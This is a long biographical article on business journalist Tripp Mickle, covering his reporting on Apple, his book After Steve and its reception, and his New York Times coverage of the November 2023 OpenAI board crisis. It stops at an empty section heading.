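# Tripp Mickle: a reporter's career from Apple to A.I. companies and Nvidia

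## Early career: sports business, alcohol and tobacco, and Apple at The Wall Street Journal

Tripp Mickle is an American business journalist who has reported on technology companies since 2016, first for The Wall Street Journal and, from April 2022, for The New York Times. For much of that time he mainly covered Apple, and that reporting led to his 2022 book about the company, *After Steve*. At The Times he went on to cover OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Nvidia, which designs most of the processors that A.I. companies use to train and run their systems.

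### From sport to Apple

Mickle graduated from Wake Forest University in North Carolina in 2003 with a degree in English literature and a minor in journalism. As a student he wrote for the campus newspaper and interned at a business paper in Greensboro, according to Wake Forest University's *Tripp Mickle, alum and journalism minor, hired by The New York Times*. He then covered sports for a small newspaper in Lake Tahoe, earned a master's degree at Columbia's Graduate School of Journalism and interned at Newsday. At Newsday he worked what his editors called "Steinbrenner watch", shouting questions at the owner of the New York Yankees as he left the stadium.

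He spent the next eight years at SportsBusiness Journal, a trade publication, where he mostly covered the business of the Olympics but also covered other sports. In November 2008, he discussed the split between Tiger Woods and Buick on the New York radio station WNYC, according to *Tripp Mickle*, the station's list of his appearances.

The Journal hired Mickle in about 2014, judging by a memo that Talking Biz News published when he moved to The Times in April 2022. In it, Pui-Wing Tam, The Times's technology editor, counted eight years of "Apple, Google, bourbon and beer". He started in the Atlanta bureau, where he covered alcohol and tobacco, including bourbon shortages and takeovers among brewers. In his Times biography, Mickle says he began reporting on technology in 2016. Roush (2021), in *WSJ reporter Mickle to take on Google beat*, says he covered Apple for four years, which is consistent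 with that date.

### Reporting on a company that does not talk

A reporter covering a company starts with the product announcements, quarterly results and securities filings it publishes, which every competing reporter also has. Anything more has to come from people and records the company doesn't control, such as suppliers, court files, government officials and former employees, or from current employees who could lose their jobs for talking.

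Apple makes that second stage unusually hard. MacRumors' *New York Times Reports on Apple's Obsession With Secrecy* (2009) describes a company that limited its own employees' access to products in development. Fifteen years later, Mickle still called getting people to talk the biggest challenge of the job. In an interview excerpted in Roush's *How NYT's Mickle approaches the Apple beat* (2024), he said Apple has a culture of "corporate omertà", after the Mafia's vow of silence. Many people refused to talk to him at first when he was reporting his book, he told Wake Forest Magazine in *After Steve*, an interview named after the book. He went back to them later, showed how much he had learned elsewhere and asked for help with the rest.

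Much of this reporting comes from anonymous sources, people whose identity the reporter knows but agrees not to publish. The reader gets only a label, such as "people familiar with the episode". A good label indicates how close the source was to the events, but not what the source stood to gain by talking, so the reader has to trust that the newspaper asked. Agreement between two newspapers may add little, since both may have called the same former employees.

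Shared bylines also make it hard to assign credit. Tam's memo lists among Mickle's achievements a story about Airbnb hosts who had made a bargain "with the devil". The Journal printed that story, *A Bargain With the Devil* (Mickle and Rana, 2020), on its front page on April 29, 2020. Mickle shared the byline with Preetika Rana, and it doesn't show who found the hosts or wrote the first draft.

### Jony Ive's departure

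Jony Ive led the team that designed Apple's products for more than two decades. On June 27, 2019, Apple announced that he would leave to start his own firm, LoveFrom, with Apple as its first client. Ive told the Financial Times that he had completed some significant projects, including Apple's new headquarters, and would "still be very involved", according to BuzzFeed News' *Jony Ive, The Designer Behind Apple's Most Iconic Products, Is Leaving*.

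Four days later the Journal published Mickle's account, which was much less mild. According to MacRumors' *WSJ* (2019), it drew on conversations over more than a year with people who had worked with Ive and people close to Apple's leadership, so Mickle had begun his reporting well before Ive resigned.

In Mickle's account, Ive pushed for the Apple Watch despite other executives' doubts, and after Tim Cook, the chief executive, approved it in 2013, Ive worked on it so intensely that he became exhausted. He told Cook that he wanted to give up daily management, and in 2015 he became chief design officer, with two deputies running the teams. The designers did not fully accept the deputies' authority. "They still wanted Jony's thumbs-up to go forward," one person told the Journal, in a passage that 9to5Mac's article *WSJ* quotes. Ive promised the software designers a "design week" every month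 but rarely attended. In late 2017, Cook asked him to resume his daily duties, and he agreed but then gradually withdrew again.

One widely repeated scene took place in January 2017 at the Battery, a club in San Francisco. Apple's security staff had brought iPhone prototypes in a sealed case, and about 20 designers needed decisions on how a phone without a home button would work. Ive arrived nearly three hours late, listened to the presentations and left without deciding the main questions. The Loop's *Jony Ive is leaving Apple, but his departure started long ago* (2019) reproduces the passage, which cites "people familiar with the episode" and quotes "a person at the meeting", as is typical of the piece's sourcing. A single unnamed person provided the figure for the watch's first-year sales, about 10 million units, which was a quarter of the forecast.

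Mickle argued that Ive's exit "cements the triumph of operations over design at Apple". People in the design studio said Ive had become "dispirited" because Cook showed little interest in how products took shape, and Ive also disliked the growing number of directors with backgrounds in finance and operations.

Cook answered the same day, which he seldom does. "The story is absurd," he wrote in an email to Dylan Byers of NBC, which The Loop printed in full in *Tim Cook, in an email to NBC reporter, calls Wall Street Journal* (2019). He said that much of the reporting and "certainly the conclusions" did not match reality, and that the story distorted "relationships, decisions and events". In the email, he did not identify any event that Mickle got wrong, or mention the Battery meeting, the watch forecast or Ive's attendance. The Journal stood by its reporting, according to Mediaite's *Apple's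 Tim Cook Hits WSJ for Report on Jony Ive's Exit*.

Journalists who cover Apple disagreed about the Journal's Jony Ive story. AppleInsider's *WSJ Jony Ive story scoffed at by Apple experts* called it clickbait. Rene Ritchie's *All the Jony Ive Drama*, in iMore, was the most useful criticism because it went through the story claim by claim. Ritchie reported that Nilay Patel of The Verge believed every word, while Matthew Panzarino of TechCrunch thought that parts of the recent coverage were inaccurate or lacked context. Ritchie's own sources told him that one anecdote, about a designer the Journal had named, was completely false. His sources were anonymous, as were the Journal's, so it is hard for a reader to tell which account is right.

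Ritchie's points about the board and the products are easier to check. Most of Apple's directors in 2019 had joined under Steve Jobs, the co-founder who died in 2011, or soon afterward. But two newer directors with financial backgrounds had replaced a software executive and a retailer, a shift in the direction Ive reportedly complained of. Ritchie also objected to the Journal's description of the Apple Watch as the one major new product since Jobs, given that AirPods had come out in 2016, and he seems right.

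The central claim, that Ive had withdrawn from daily work years before he resigned, is well supported. Bloomberg had reported much the same thing on June 28, before the Journal's story appeared. The Star's *Inside Apple's long goodbye to design chief Jony Ive* (2019), a reprint of that report, counts at least six departures from the design team in three years, and Fortune (2019), citing Bloomberg, reports that Ive came to headquarters only a couple of times a week. Even Ritchie accepted that Ive had handed over routine management, and disputed only that this left the team without direction. The claim that Cook was indifferent to design is much weaker. It describes how some people in the studio felt, Cook denied it, and it is hard to see what evidence could settle it.

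In July 2022, three years after Ive promised to stay involved with Apple, Mickle, by then at The Times, reported that Ive and the company had agreed to stop working together. He also reported that their 2019 contract was worth more than $100 million. Six Colors' *The last vestige of Jony Ive era ends* (2022) quotes the Times report. The Times report adds to Mickle's earlier story but doesn't corroborate it, since he reported both and again used unnamed sources.

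### Cook and Trump

In October 2019 the Journal described how Cook had built a working relationship with President Trump, in a story that Tam's memo credits to Mickle. Trump summoned Cook to a meeting in New York the month after the 2016 election, and Apple executives debated whether he should skip it, according to 9to5Mac's *WSJ report explores Tim Cook's 'unlikely' relationship with President Trump*. They feared that Trump would attack the company for manufacturing in China and encrypting its phones.

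By August 2019 Cook could phone President Trump. He argued that tariffs on Chinese imports would put the iPhone at a disadvantage to its rivals, and the administration postponed the tariffs that would have applied to the phone. AppleInsider attributes the account to sources close to both Apple and the administration. That makes it better sourced than the Ive story, because the two sides had different interests in how it was told. Fox Business' *Trump and Apple's Tim Cook are unlikely bedfellows*, also citing the Journal, adds that Cook had reached Trump through Jared Kushner, the president's son-in-law.

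Trump confirmed a good deal of this in public. He called Cook a great executive "because he calls me and others don't". That establishes that Cook called him, but it is weaker evidence that the calls moved the tariff date. Le Mahieu, in *Trump Remembers Time Apple's Tim Cook Called To 'Kiss My Ass'*, reports what Trump said years later, when Apple announced that Cook would step down as chief executive. Trump recalled that their first contact came during his first term, when Cook phoned for help with a "fairly large problem". The Journal had reported that Trump contacted Cook first, before taking office. Both accounts say that Cook personally asked for help and got it.

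### The Blevinator

Mickle's next long Apple profile, in January 2020, was of Tony Blevins, the vice president of procurement, who was nicknamed "the Blevinator" and pushed suppliers to cut their prices. According to 9to5Mac's *Apple VP profile details aggressive cost-saving efforts and tense supplier relationships*, Cook had worked with Blevins at IBM in the 1990s and in 2000 recruited him to Apple, where his first purchases included toilet paper.

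The profile used anecdotes about Blevins to show how Apple kept its margins so high. When Apple needed curved glass for its new headquarters, he invited the competing glassmakers to Hong Kong and put them in separate conference rooms to bid, according to The Loop's *WSJ profiles 'The Blevinator,' Apple's VP of Procurement who handles supplier negotiations* (2020). Input repeated the profile's account of him haggling a $5 necklace down to $2 on holiday in Hawaii.

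The most serious passage concerned Qualcomm, which makes modem chips and was in a legal fight with Apple over royalties. Blevins pressed Apple's subcontractors to stop paying Qualcomm, which deprived it of $8 billion. The article attributed this to "court documents and people who recall the case", according to Cult of Mac. Outsiders can look up court filings, so this account is easier to verify than most of the Ive story.

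Critics objected to Apple's conduct, but few disputed the profile's accuracy. Talking Logistics' *Apple Still 'Old School' in Procurement and Supplier Relationship Management* (2020) treated Apple's conduct as another example of a large customer bullying its suppliers. Blevins left Apple in 2022 after a TikTok video showed him making crude remarks. Employees then told Fortune (2022) that he had helped increase profit margins and would be hard to replace, which is roughly what Mickle had written two years earlier.

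### Airbnb's overextended hosts

The story that Mickle wrote with Rana in April 2020 was not about Apple, and unlike the Ive story, it named nearly everyone in it, gave their ages or towns, and described their debts. Fox Business' *'A bargain with the devil'* carries the full text. Cheryl Dopp, a 54-year-old technology contractor, had $22,000 in monthly expenses on properties she rented out largely through Airbnb, and lost about $10,000 in bookings overnight in March. Jennifer and David Landrum of Atlanta leased 18 apartments and managed 21 more. They grossed about $1.5 million a year but could pay only part of April's rent.

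These people had borrowed against income that the pandemic removed. Airbnb made it worse by giving guests full refunds for stays between March 14 and May 31, overriding hosts' own cancellation terms. It later offered hosts 25% of what they would have received for a canceled booking.

Because a few ruined hosts could not show how common the problem was, the reporters also cited figures from AirDNA, a market-research firm. It estimated that only a third of Airbnb's US listings for entire homes belonged to hosts with a single property. Airbnb's spokesman, Nick Papas, said that the company could not comment on the accuracy of AirDNA's data, but that more than 70% of hosts worldwide had just one listing. The two figures can both be true because Papas was counting hosts worldwide and AirDNA was counting homes in the United States. A US host with 30 apartments counts once in his figure and 30 times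 in AirDNA's. The story also reported that most real-estate economists thought Airbnb had too few properties to set off a housing crisis.

### The Cook profile, book leave and Google

Mickle published a long profile of Cook in August 2020. By then his Apple stories followed a recognizable pattern. He used a relationship between two powerful people, such as Ive and Cook or Cook and Trump, to explain how the company made its money. The explanation tended to involve the supply chain and, in the Trump story, Washington as well.

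John Gruber, who writes the Apple site Daring Fireball, judged the Cook profile "largely fair" and thought Mickle had tried very hard to get people who knew Cook to talk. But Gruber (2020) questioned the evidence for one line near the top, about loyal customers agonizing over Apple's future after Jobs died. This small complaint resembles the stronger objections to the Ive story, whose reported scenes held up better under scrutiny than the sweeping claims around them.

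Mickle took about seven months of leave, starting in the summer of 2020, to write his book. In March 2021 the Journal assigned him to cover Google, while regulators were examining its business practices. *Tripp Mickle*, an entry in Prowly's media database, lists headlines from this period on Google's record sales, its plan for a hybrid working week and Ohio's argument that the state should treat the search engine as a public utility. He stayed on the beat for about a year, until The Times hired him to cover Apple again.

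## "After Steve": the book's case about Apple and the replies to it

William Morrow published Mickle's book, *After Steve: How Apple Became a Trillion-Dollar Company and Lost Its Soul*, on May 3, 2022. The book argues that Apple under Tim Cook became far richer than Wall Street had expected when Steve Jobs died, while its designers lost their authority over what the company made and Jony Ive withdrew and then left. An early review in Publishers Weekly quoted Mickle's bluntest statement of this argument, that "the creative soul of Apple had been eclipsed by the machine".

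Mickle had already argued much of this in his 2019 Journal article on Ive's departure. In the book, he makes the case through a 512-page double biography of Ive and Cook. It opens with Ive's childhood in England and Cook's in Alabama, according to Quillette's *Apple's Depressing Denouement*. Chapters alternate between the two men, and most of the story runs from 2011 to 2019, according to 9to5Mac's *'After Steve' book review and tidbits*.

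Mickle interviewed more than 200 current and former Apple employees, along with relatives, friends, suppliers, competitors and government officials. He also used court filings, recordings, books and news articles, as Todd Kushner notes in the Washington Independent Review of Books. Mickle took some of the book's extensive dialogue from recordings and "reconstructed" the rest from the recollections of people familiar with the events, according to ITWriting's *Book review*.

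When Wake Forest Magazine asked Mickle whether he had interviewed Cook and Ive, he said he couldn't go into all the sourcing, but that he had sought out people around them and asked their representatives for feedback. When the book describes Ive's feelings, readers therefore can't tell whether Mickle learned of them from Ive, a friend or an engineer who was in the room. In an extract that Fast Company's Middle East edition printed, Ive and Alan Dye, the head of interface design, take offense at a man's email, and the man tells his friends that it was about his own lack of joy and not about Apple. This is the man's side of the story, and Mickle may have heard it second-hand.

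### The argument

Before he died, Jobs studied Sony, Polaroid and Disney, which had all floundered after losing their founders, Mickle told Wake Forest Magazine. Jobs left Ive to look after the products and Cook to run the company and get the products manufactured, mostly in China.

Ive's authority had depended on Jobs. According to 9to5Mac's *John Ternus set to re-establish importance of Apple's design team*, Jobs told his biographer, Walter Isaacson, that he had set up Apple so that only he had more operational power than Ive. Mickle compares Jobs to an editor whom Ive relied on to make his designs as good as they could be. Mickle writes that Cook, an industrial engineer, "seldom went to the design studio to see Ive's team work".

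Ive's formal power grew at first. His first product idea after Jobs's death was the Apple Watch. Scott Forstall, who ran the iPhone's software, feared that a computer on the wrist would distract people even more than the phone did, and he preferred a system for searching television channels by voice. Cook had to choose between the two. Apple built the watch, Cook fired Forstall, and Ive took over software design as well.

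The next dispute was over how to sell the watch. Ive wanted to present it as a fashion accessory, while Apple's marketers preferred something more traditional, according to *'After Steve' Examines the Tensions That Led to Jony Ive's Departure From Apple* (2022), a summary of the excerpt printed in The Times. For the unveiling in September 2014, at a community college near Apple's headquarters, Ive proposed removing two dozen trees and putting up a white tent. The event cost $25 million, and the marketers at the table were "aghast", according to a passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *The Disentanglement of Jony Ive From Apple*. The watch got a lukewarm reception, though sales improved as Apple added health features and better batteries.

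Ive had other frustrations in these years besides the tent. According to colleagues cited by Mickle, Ive "fumed about corporate bloat" and struggled with the move from making devices to developing services. This part of the excerpt appears in MacDailyNews' *Why Steve Jobs picked Tim Cook as his successor* (2022).

After Ive gave up daily management in 2015, much of his attention went to Apple's new headquarters. According to Jon Gertner's review in The Washington Post, Ive searched the world for exceptionally clear glass, which Mickle estimates cost as much as $1 billion. Investors were pressing Cook to keep an enormous company growing, and he found that growth in subscriptions, such as Apple Music and Apple TV, that he could sell to existing iPhone owners. Investors had asked for years what the next new device would be, and Mickle writes that Cook's answer was "There isn't one." Ive resigned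 in 2019. Mickle writes that Cook "had squeezed more out of the artist than the artist had to give".

In the epilogue Mickle blames both Cook and Ive for Apple's failure to produce another device as important as the iPhone. He faults Cook for "aloofness and unknowability", which made him a poor partner for Ive, and Ive for taking on software design and management duties "that he soon came to disdain". Publishers Weekly took the book's main point to be that the choice of Cook, an operations man, changed Apple more than anything else. Mickle's own view seems much more mixed than his subtitle. He defended Jobs's choice of Cook to Wake Forest Magazine, saying Apple most needed someone who could get iPhones made by the hundred million. He also said that many people who were close to Jobs think Apple would have been less successful over that decade if Jobs had lived. He was "sympathetic to Jony",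 he said, but Cook was "the adult in the room".

### Errors, omissions and the missing iPhone

Few reviewers challenged the book's facts, and the errors they found were small. Nick Heer of Pixel Envy checked the tree story against aerial photographs. Apple did move several trees, but they were young and not large, and he thought Mickle had made the job sound harder than it was. Heer also objected to the line about Cook and Ive "embodying nearly 40 years of collaboration", which adds together two Apple careers of about 20 years each. Another reviewer, in an extract on the review site Book Marks, pointed out that Jobs's biological father came from Syria, not Iran.

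The book's omissions matter more. Zac Hall, in the 9to5Mac review, was surprised to find nothing about the butterfly keyboard, a very thin, failure-prone design that Apple used in its laptops during Ive's last years at the company. The ITWriting reviewer complained that Mickle had missed Apple's own processors, which began replacing Intel's in the Mac in November 2020, and never mentioned Johny Srouji, the executive in charge of them. The reviewer considered the processors an advance on the scale of the iPhone. David Sparks, responding in *On Jony Ive's Influence* to the Times excerpt rather than the whole book, thought the newest MacBook Pro, with its Apple processor and useful ports, was far better than the minimalist one it replaced.

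Together, these complaints suggest that some of Apple's products got better after the designers lost power. Mickle reports an earlier case of the same problem. In 2010 Forstall found that a prototype iPhone 4 was dropping calls because Ive, who wanted a slimmer phone, had wrapped the antenna around its edge. Jobs was still in charge, so his editing did not catch every flaw.

Clay Shirky, a vice provost at New York University, made the best argument against the book in his review for The Times. He admired the reporting but called the epilogue's suggestion that Cook and Ive had missed a chance to follow the iPhone "hooey". Apple made nothing else as important as the iPhone before or after Jobs died, he wrote. He argued that "there was not another such device to be made" and that Mickle's own reporting showed it. Heer noted that none of Apple's competitors had invented such a product either.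 Kushner, who liked the book, wrote that Apple had scaled back the watch and its planned car because its goals were too ambitious for the technology, a different explanation from a clash of personalities.

Shirky's objection seems right about the epilogue. If no successor to the iPhone was possible, it makes little sense to blame anyone for not producing one. But the objection doesn't address the claim that designers lost their authority at Apple, which could be true whether or not another iPhone was possible.

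### Whether a company can lose its soul

Other reviewers accepted most of Mickle's account but objected to the word "soul". In *Tim Cook's commerce triumphed over Jony Ive's art. Apple should be thankful*, published in Fortune, Carpenter (2022) admitted that he had not read the book and was reacting to its title and excerpt. He wrote that Apple had perhaps lost some of its luster if a company's soul is how its products make people feel. But he thought a company's "cultural and financial position" was a much better measure of its soul, and by that measure Apple had never been in better shape. Carpenter is plainly right by this second definition, but Mickle would hardly disagree, since half of his subtitle is about how rich Apple became.

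Gertner rejected the idea altogether. He doubted that any corporation has a soul and thought the notion echoed Jobs's old sales pitch that Apple was more than a company that made money. He considered Cook a principled chief executive who had respected Apple's traditions. He found it hard to feel sorry for Ive, who had a $300,000 chauffeur-driven Bentley. Even so, he called the book "impressively reported".

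Another review on Book Marks called the book "informative, if myopic", because Mickle barely mentions the suicides of workers at a factory that assembled Apple products. The reviewer thought the focus on two executives left too little room for how Apple's success had harmed other people.

*'How Technocrats Triumphed at Apple' skewered by readers* (Elmer-DeWitt, 2022) reports that readers of The Times disliked the excerpt. Neither Apple nor Cook appears to have answered the book in public, which is a little surprising because Cook had attacked the 2019 article and, before that, Yukari Iwatani Kane's *Haunted Empire*, a 2014 book with a similar theme. He called Kane's book "nonsense", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Book predicting a bleak future for Apple without Steve Jobs is 'nonsense'*. Time reported that Kane had concluded Apple would fail without Jobs. Apple's later growth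 proved her wrong, but it can't refute Mickle, because he says that Apple grew.

The book makes two claims about Apple's "soul." One is about who at Apple decides what it makes, which evidence can settle. The other is about what Apple stood for and whether it still does, and the reviewers who argued over that were disagreeing about what they admire in a company.

### Apple after the book

Cook's financial record has improved further since 2022. Apple's market value rose from about $350 billion to $4 trillion under Cook, according to the company's April 2026 announcement of his successor. By the end of August it was $4.6 trillion, according to *Apple's new era* in Fortune (Herrera, 2026). Annual revenue rose from $108 billion in 2011 to $479 billion in the fiscal year that ended in September 2026 (Apple, 2026).

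Services brought in $123.3 billion of that, about a quarter, according to *Apple Services reaches new all-time revenue high* (Shubham, 2026). In the most recent quarter, they made up 27.6% of revenue but 43.7% of gross margin (revenue minus the direct cost of what a company sells), according to *Apple Reports Q4 2026 Revenue of $114.5 Billion* (Voorhees, 2026). Mickle was right that services would become central to how Apple makes money. But Apple is still a company that sells devices. The iPhone accounted for half of revenue, and its sales grew by 17.5% over the year, against 9.8% for services.

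Apple's record with new kinds of device is weaker. Its April statement credits Cook with three new categories: the Watch, AirPods and the Vision Pro, a headset that went on sale in 2024. The Watch and AirPods came out while Ive was still at Apple, and Mickle credits them to him. The Vision Pro is the only new category since Ive left, and Herrera (2026), in *Can Apple's incoming CEO bring back the product design mojo*, lists it among Apple's commercial disappointments. The headset shows that Cook had not given up on new devices, so "There isn't one" was too strong. Its poor sales fit Mickle's view that Apple had lost its touch and Shirky's view equally well.

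The car is harder to judge. In the book, Ive shows Cook his idea for it in the fall of 2015. They sit in a mock-up of a lounge-like cabin while an actor outside plays Siri, Apple's voice assistant, reading from a script. Ive pretends to look out of the window and asks about a restaurant they have supposedly just passed. Some of the engineers watching worry that the project is as fictional as the demonstration. In 2022 Mickle told Wake Forest Magazine that Apple was still struggling with the self-driving software and that people expected the car in 2025 or later. Apple canceled the car in 2024, and Mickle co-wrote The Times's account of why it failed.

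The cancellation bears out Mickle's reporting and the engineers' fears, but it gives less support to his thesis. Ive had plenty of influence over the car at the time of the demonstration, but he lacked technology that could do what he imagined. This is roughly Kushner's explanation, and giving the designers more power would not have helped.

The best evidence for Mickle's case is the design team's loss of people and influence. In June 2026 Mark Gurman of Bloomberg reported that the team had less influence than at any time in decades and no real representation among Apple's top executives. The Next Web's *Apple's design studio has lost nearly every Jony Ive-era designer* summarizes his account. After Ive left, Evans Hankey ran industrial design but reported to Jeff Williams, the chief operating officer, who had no design background. When she left too, Williams managed the group himself instead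 of replacing her. Nearly all of Ive's designers then retired, started their own firms or joined him at LoveFrom, which now works with OpenAI. Dye went to Meta in December 2025.

Gurman's description of the mood inside the studio is hard to check, but the departures and reporting lines are much easier to confirm. In 2022 Mickle wrote that it was "unclear if design will ever regain its position" in decisions about products. Four years later design had not regained that position, and by most accounts its influence had declined further.

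Former employees told Fortune much the same thing in July 2026. Christopher Stringer, a designer, left in 2017 after nearly 22 years, frustrated that Apple had treated the HomePod speaker he worked on as an accessory. The article is only partly independent support for Mickle's account, because both rely on former design and hardware staff and the article takes one of its anecdotes from *After Steve*. It also calls Cook's tenure "enormously successful" by the numbers.

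John Ternus, who had run hardware engineering, succeeded Cook as chief executive on September 1, 2026 (Christoffel, 2026, *John Ternus just revealed his priorities in first introduction as Apple CEO*). Cook became executive chairman, a job that includes dealing with governments. Opinion at the handover divided much as it had over the book. AppleInsider's *Both Tim Cook & John Ternus are the right guys* (2026) credited Cook with making Apple a "financial and cultural juggernaut". Kahney (2026), in *John Ternus faces classic dilemma as he takes over as Apple CEO*, thought the hardest question for Ternus was whether to protect Apple's dominant products or replace them with something new. In Fortune, Herrera wrote that Apple had not truly surprised its customers for some time.

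Before he took over, Ternus told employees that "design is core to what we do at Apple". He would have had little reason to say so if the designers had kept their old authority. Gurman expected him to shake up the design team. In his first quarterly report, in November, Ternus presented a folding phone called the iPhone Duo, new hardware for the home and the first Macs with touch screens. Samsung and others had been selling folding phones for years. Apple must have developed most of these products under Cook, so Cook will deserve much of the credit if they sell well.

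## The New York Times: from Apple to OpenAI and the A.I. business

The Times hired Mickle in April 2022 to cover Apple. That September he wrote articles about new iPhones and China's growing role in making them, which The Japan Times reprinted. By July 2024 he was describing his beat as "Apple and now, Nvidia" in an interview with a Times colleague that Roush excerpted. In April 2025 he took over coverage of Google and its parent company, Alphabet, after Nico Grant left the paper. Roush (2025) reported in *Mickle to take on Google/Alphabet beat at NY Times* that he would keep covering Apple until The Times found a replacement. By November 2026 his title was Silicon Valley reporter.

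In the 2024 interview, Mickle said that the technology industry "changes almost every three years thematically". He said the theme had for a while been regulators' scrutiny of the biggest companies, followed by ChatGPT and the rush to develop generative A.I., which produces text, images or code from a prompt. His own articles suggest that these themes overlap more than this implies. In the first half of 2024, he wrote about the Justice Department's antitrust suit against Apple and Europe's new rules for its App Store, as well as OpenAI's rising valuation and Apple's late start in A.I.

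Although OpenAI was not one of these assignments, Mickle began reporting regularly on the company during its leadership crisis in November 2023, when The Times put at least six reporters on the story.

### Five days in November

OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 as a nonprofit to build safe A.I. that would benefit humanity. Private donations could not pay for enough computing power, so OpenAI added a for-profit subsidiary and raised billions of dollars, mostly from Microsoft. The nonprofit's board kept control, and its directors owed their duty to "humanity, not OpenAI investors", according to the company's website.

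On Friday, November 17, 2023, four of the six directors used that control to fire Sam Altman, the chief executive. They were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Helen Toner, a director of strategy at a Georgetown University research center; Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora; and Tasha McCauley, a researcher at the Rand Corporation. In public they said only that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with them. Nearly all of the company's employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft. Late the next Tuesday, the board agreed to take him back, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats.

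Mickle shared the byline on at least eight Times articles about Altman's firing and return. The most revealing, by Metz, Mickle and Isaac, appeared just afterward and described the quarrels before the firing. Toner had co-written a research paper that, in Altman's view, criticized OpenAI's safety efforts and praised those of Anthropic, its main rival. In an email to colleagues, Altman wrote that he had reprimanded her and that the paper was dangerous to the company while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating its use of data. The reporters had seen the email, so this is the best-documented part of the article. Senior leaders including Sutskever then discussed removing Toner from the board, but the reporters' only source for this was one unnamed participant.

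The directors had also spent months arguing over how to fill empty seats. Three members had left in 2023, and the remaining six vetted four candidates for one seat without agreeing on any.

Both stories have held up well. Elon Musk, a co-founder who left OpenAI in 2018, sued the company and Altman in 2024, and in October 2025 his lawyers questioned Sutskever under oath. In the excerpts reproduced in *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, Sutskever confirmed what the article's single anonymous source had said about Toner's removal. He said he had discussed it with Altman and had supported it at one point, because he thought her paper was "not far from obviously inappropriate".

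Sutskever's testimony also makes the empty board seats look more important than they did in 2023. He said he had considered replacing Altman for at least a year but had to wait until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". A series of departures created that majority. One or two new directors could have undone it, which would explain why neither side gave way.

Another claim in the article is still in dispute. Metz, Mickle and Isaac reported, citing three people, that the researchers who left in 2021 to found Anthropic had first asked the board to push Altman out. Anthropic replied that there had been "no attempt to 'oust' Sam Altman" when its founders left. In his deposition, Sutskever recalled that Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have its president, Greg Brockman, fired. That shows a power struggle, but over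 Brockman's job rather than Altman's.

### The December reconstruction

In December 2023 Mickle, Metz, Isaac and Karen Weise published a much longer account, based on interviews with more than 25 people. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Inside OpenAI’s crisis over the future of artificial intelligence* reprints it in full. It opens with Altman joining a video call from a Las Vegas hotel, expecting to see only Sutskever but finding three other directors too. When they fired him, he asked, "How can I help?", but within hours he had changed his mind and begun to fight his removal.

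The reporters explained especially well how Altman won. Brian Chesky, the chief executive of Airbnb, and the investor Ron Conway urged him not to give up. More than two dozen supporters worked on laptops in Altman's house. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, asked D'Angelo, who said no, whether Altman had done anything nefarious. Nadella then backed Altman and offered him a job, which let Altman threaten to take OpenAI's staff with him. OpenAI's lawyer had advised the directors to limit what they said in public, and they couldn't give their own executives an example of the dishonesty they alleged.

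In one example from the article, Altman told other directors after the quarrel over Toner's paper that McCauley wanted Toner off the board, according to people with knowledge of the conversations. When they asked McCauley, she said this was "absolutely false". An OpenAI spokesperson said the account "significantly differs from Sam's recollection". The Star's *OpenAI’s Altman ouster was result of drawn-out tensions* (2023) gives much the same version, citing multiple people who may well have been the ones who talked to The Times.

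Two people also told the reporters that Sutskever had threatened to quit after Altman promoted another researcher to Sutskever's level, and that the board took this as an ultimatum. Sutskever's lawyer called the claim "categorically false".

### A.I. safety or a loss of trust

The December article offers two explanations for the firing and doesn't quite choose between them. One is that it was the climax of a long conflict between people alarmed by A.I. and people who saw it as a source of profit and prestige. The other is that the directors had stopped believing what Altman told them. The article gives the first more prominence, but most of the incidents it describes support the second. For instance, the board worried that Altman wasn't sharing all his plans for a chip venture in the Middle East.

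From the start, OpenAI's own statements attributed Altman's firing to a breakdown of trust. The next day, Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told employees that it did not result from "malfeasance or anything related to our financial, business, safety, or security/privacy practices". His memo, printed in Axios' *No "malfeasance" behind Sam Altman's firing, OpenAI memo says* (2023), blamed a "breakdown in communications". Lightcap was not a director, however, and OpenAI had good reason to rule out a safety problem because it was trying to calm its customers. In March 2024 the law firm WilmerHale, which the new board had hired to investigate, also found a "loss of trust". It concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", according to Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024).

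The best evidence came from sworn testimony at the trial of Musk's lawsuit in the spring of 2026. Toner testified that there was "no one single cause". Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) reported in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* that she described a pattern of behavior related to Altman's "honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight". Sutskever confirmed that he had written a memo for the independent directors accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Altman disputed this and told the court he was honest and trustworthy.

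Safety was still an issue. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, testified that Altman had once told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board. She did not believe him, according to Futurism's *Under Oath*. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarizes a book excerpt by Keach Hagey of The Wall Street Journal, also traces the directors' distrust partly to what Altman told them about safety approvals in the winter of 2022. Sutskever told the court that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including safe artificial general intelligence (AGI), the radio station 97.9 WEVE reported.

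Some directors also seemed to act on strong views about safety after the firing. Sutskever said in his deposition that the board discussed a merger that weekend in which Anthropic, a company known for its focus on safety, would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. He opposed it, the other directors were "a lot more supportive", and the talks ended quickly. The December article doesn't mention the talks, which are better evidence of what the directors were prepared to do with OpenAI once Altman was gone than of why they had fired him.

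On balance, a loss of trust explains Altman's firing much better than a dispute over A.I. safety does. The two overlap because colleagues thought he had misled them about safety reviews, among other things, and because directors who feared the technology had more reason to care whether its chief developer was honest. But no witness said the directors fired him for moving too fast. The specific scenes in the coverage have held up better than its broader theme, as was also true of Mickle's 2019 article on Ive.

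The evidence that Altman deserved the distrust is thinner than a 52-page memo might suggest. Sutskever testified that most or all of his screenshots came from Murati. He had not checked her account with Lightcap, Brockman or the other executives he named, because "it didn't occur to me". He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", and he thought an inexperienced board had rushed the process. The trial was also a poor setting for a neutral inquiry. Musk, who owns a competing A.I. company, cast himself as the defender of OpenAI's original safety mission while his lawyers attacked Altman's credibility, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026).

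### Mira Murati's role

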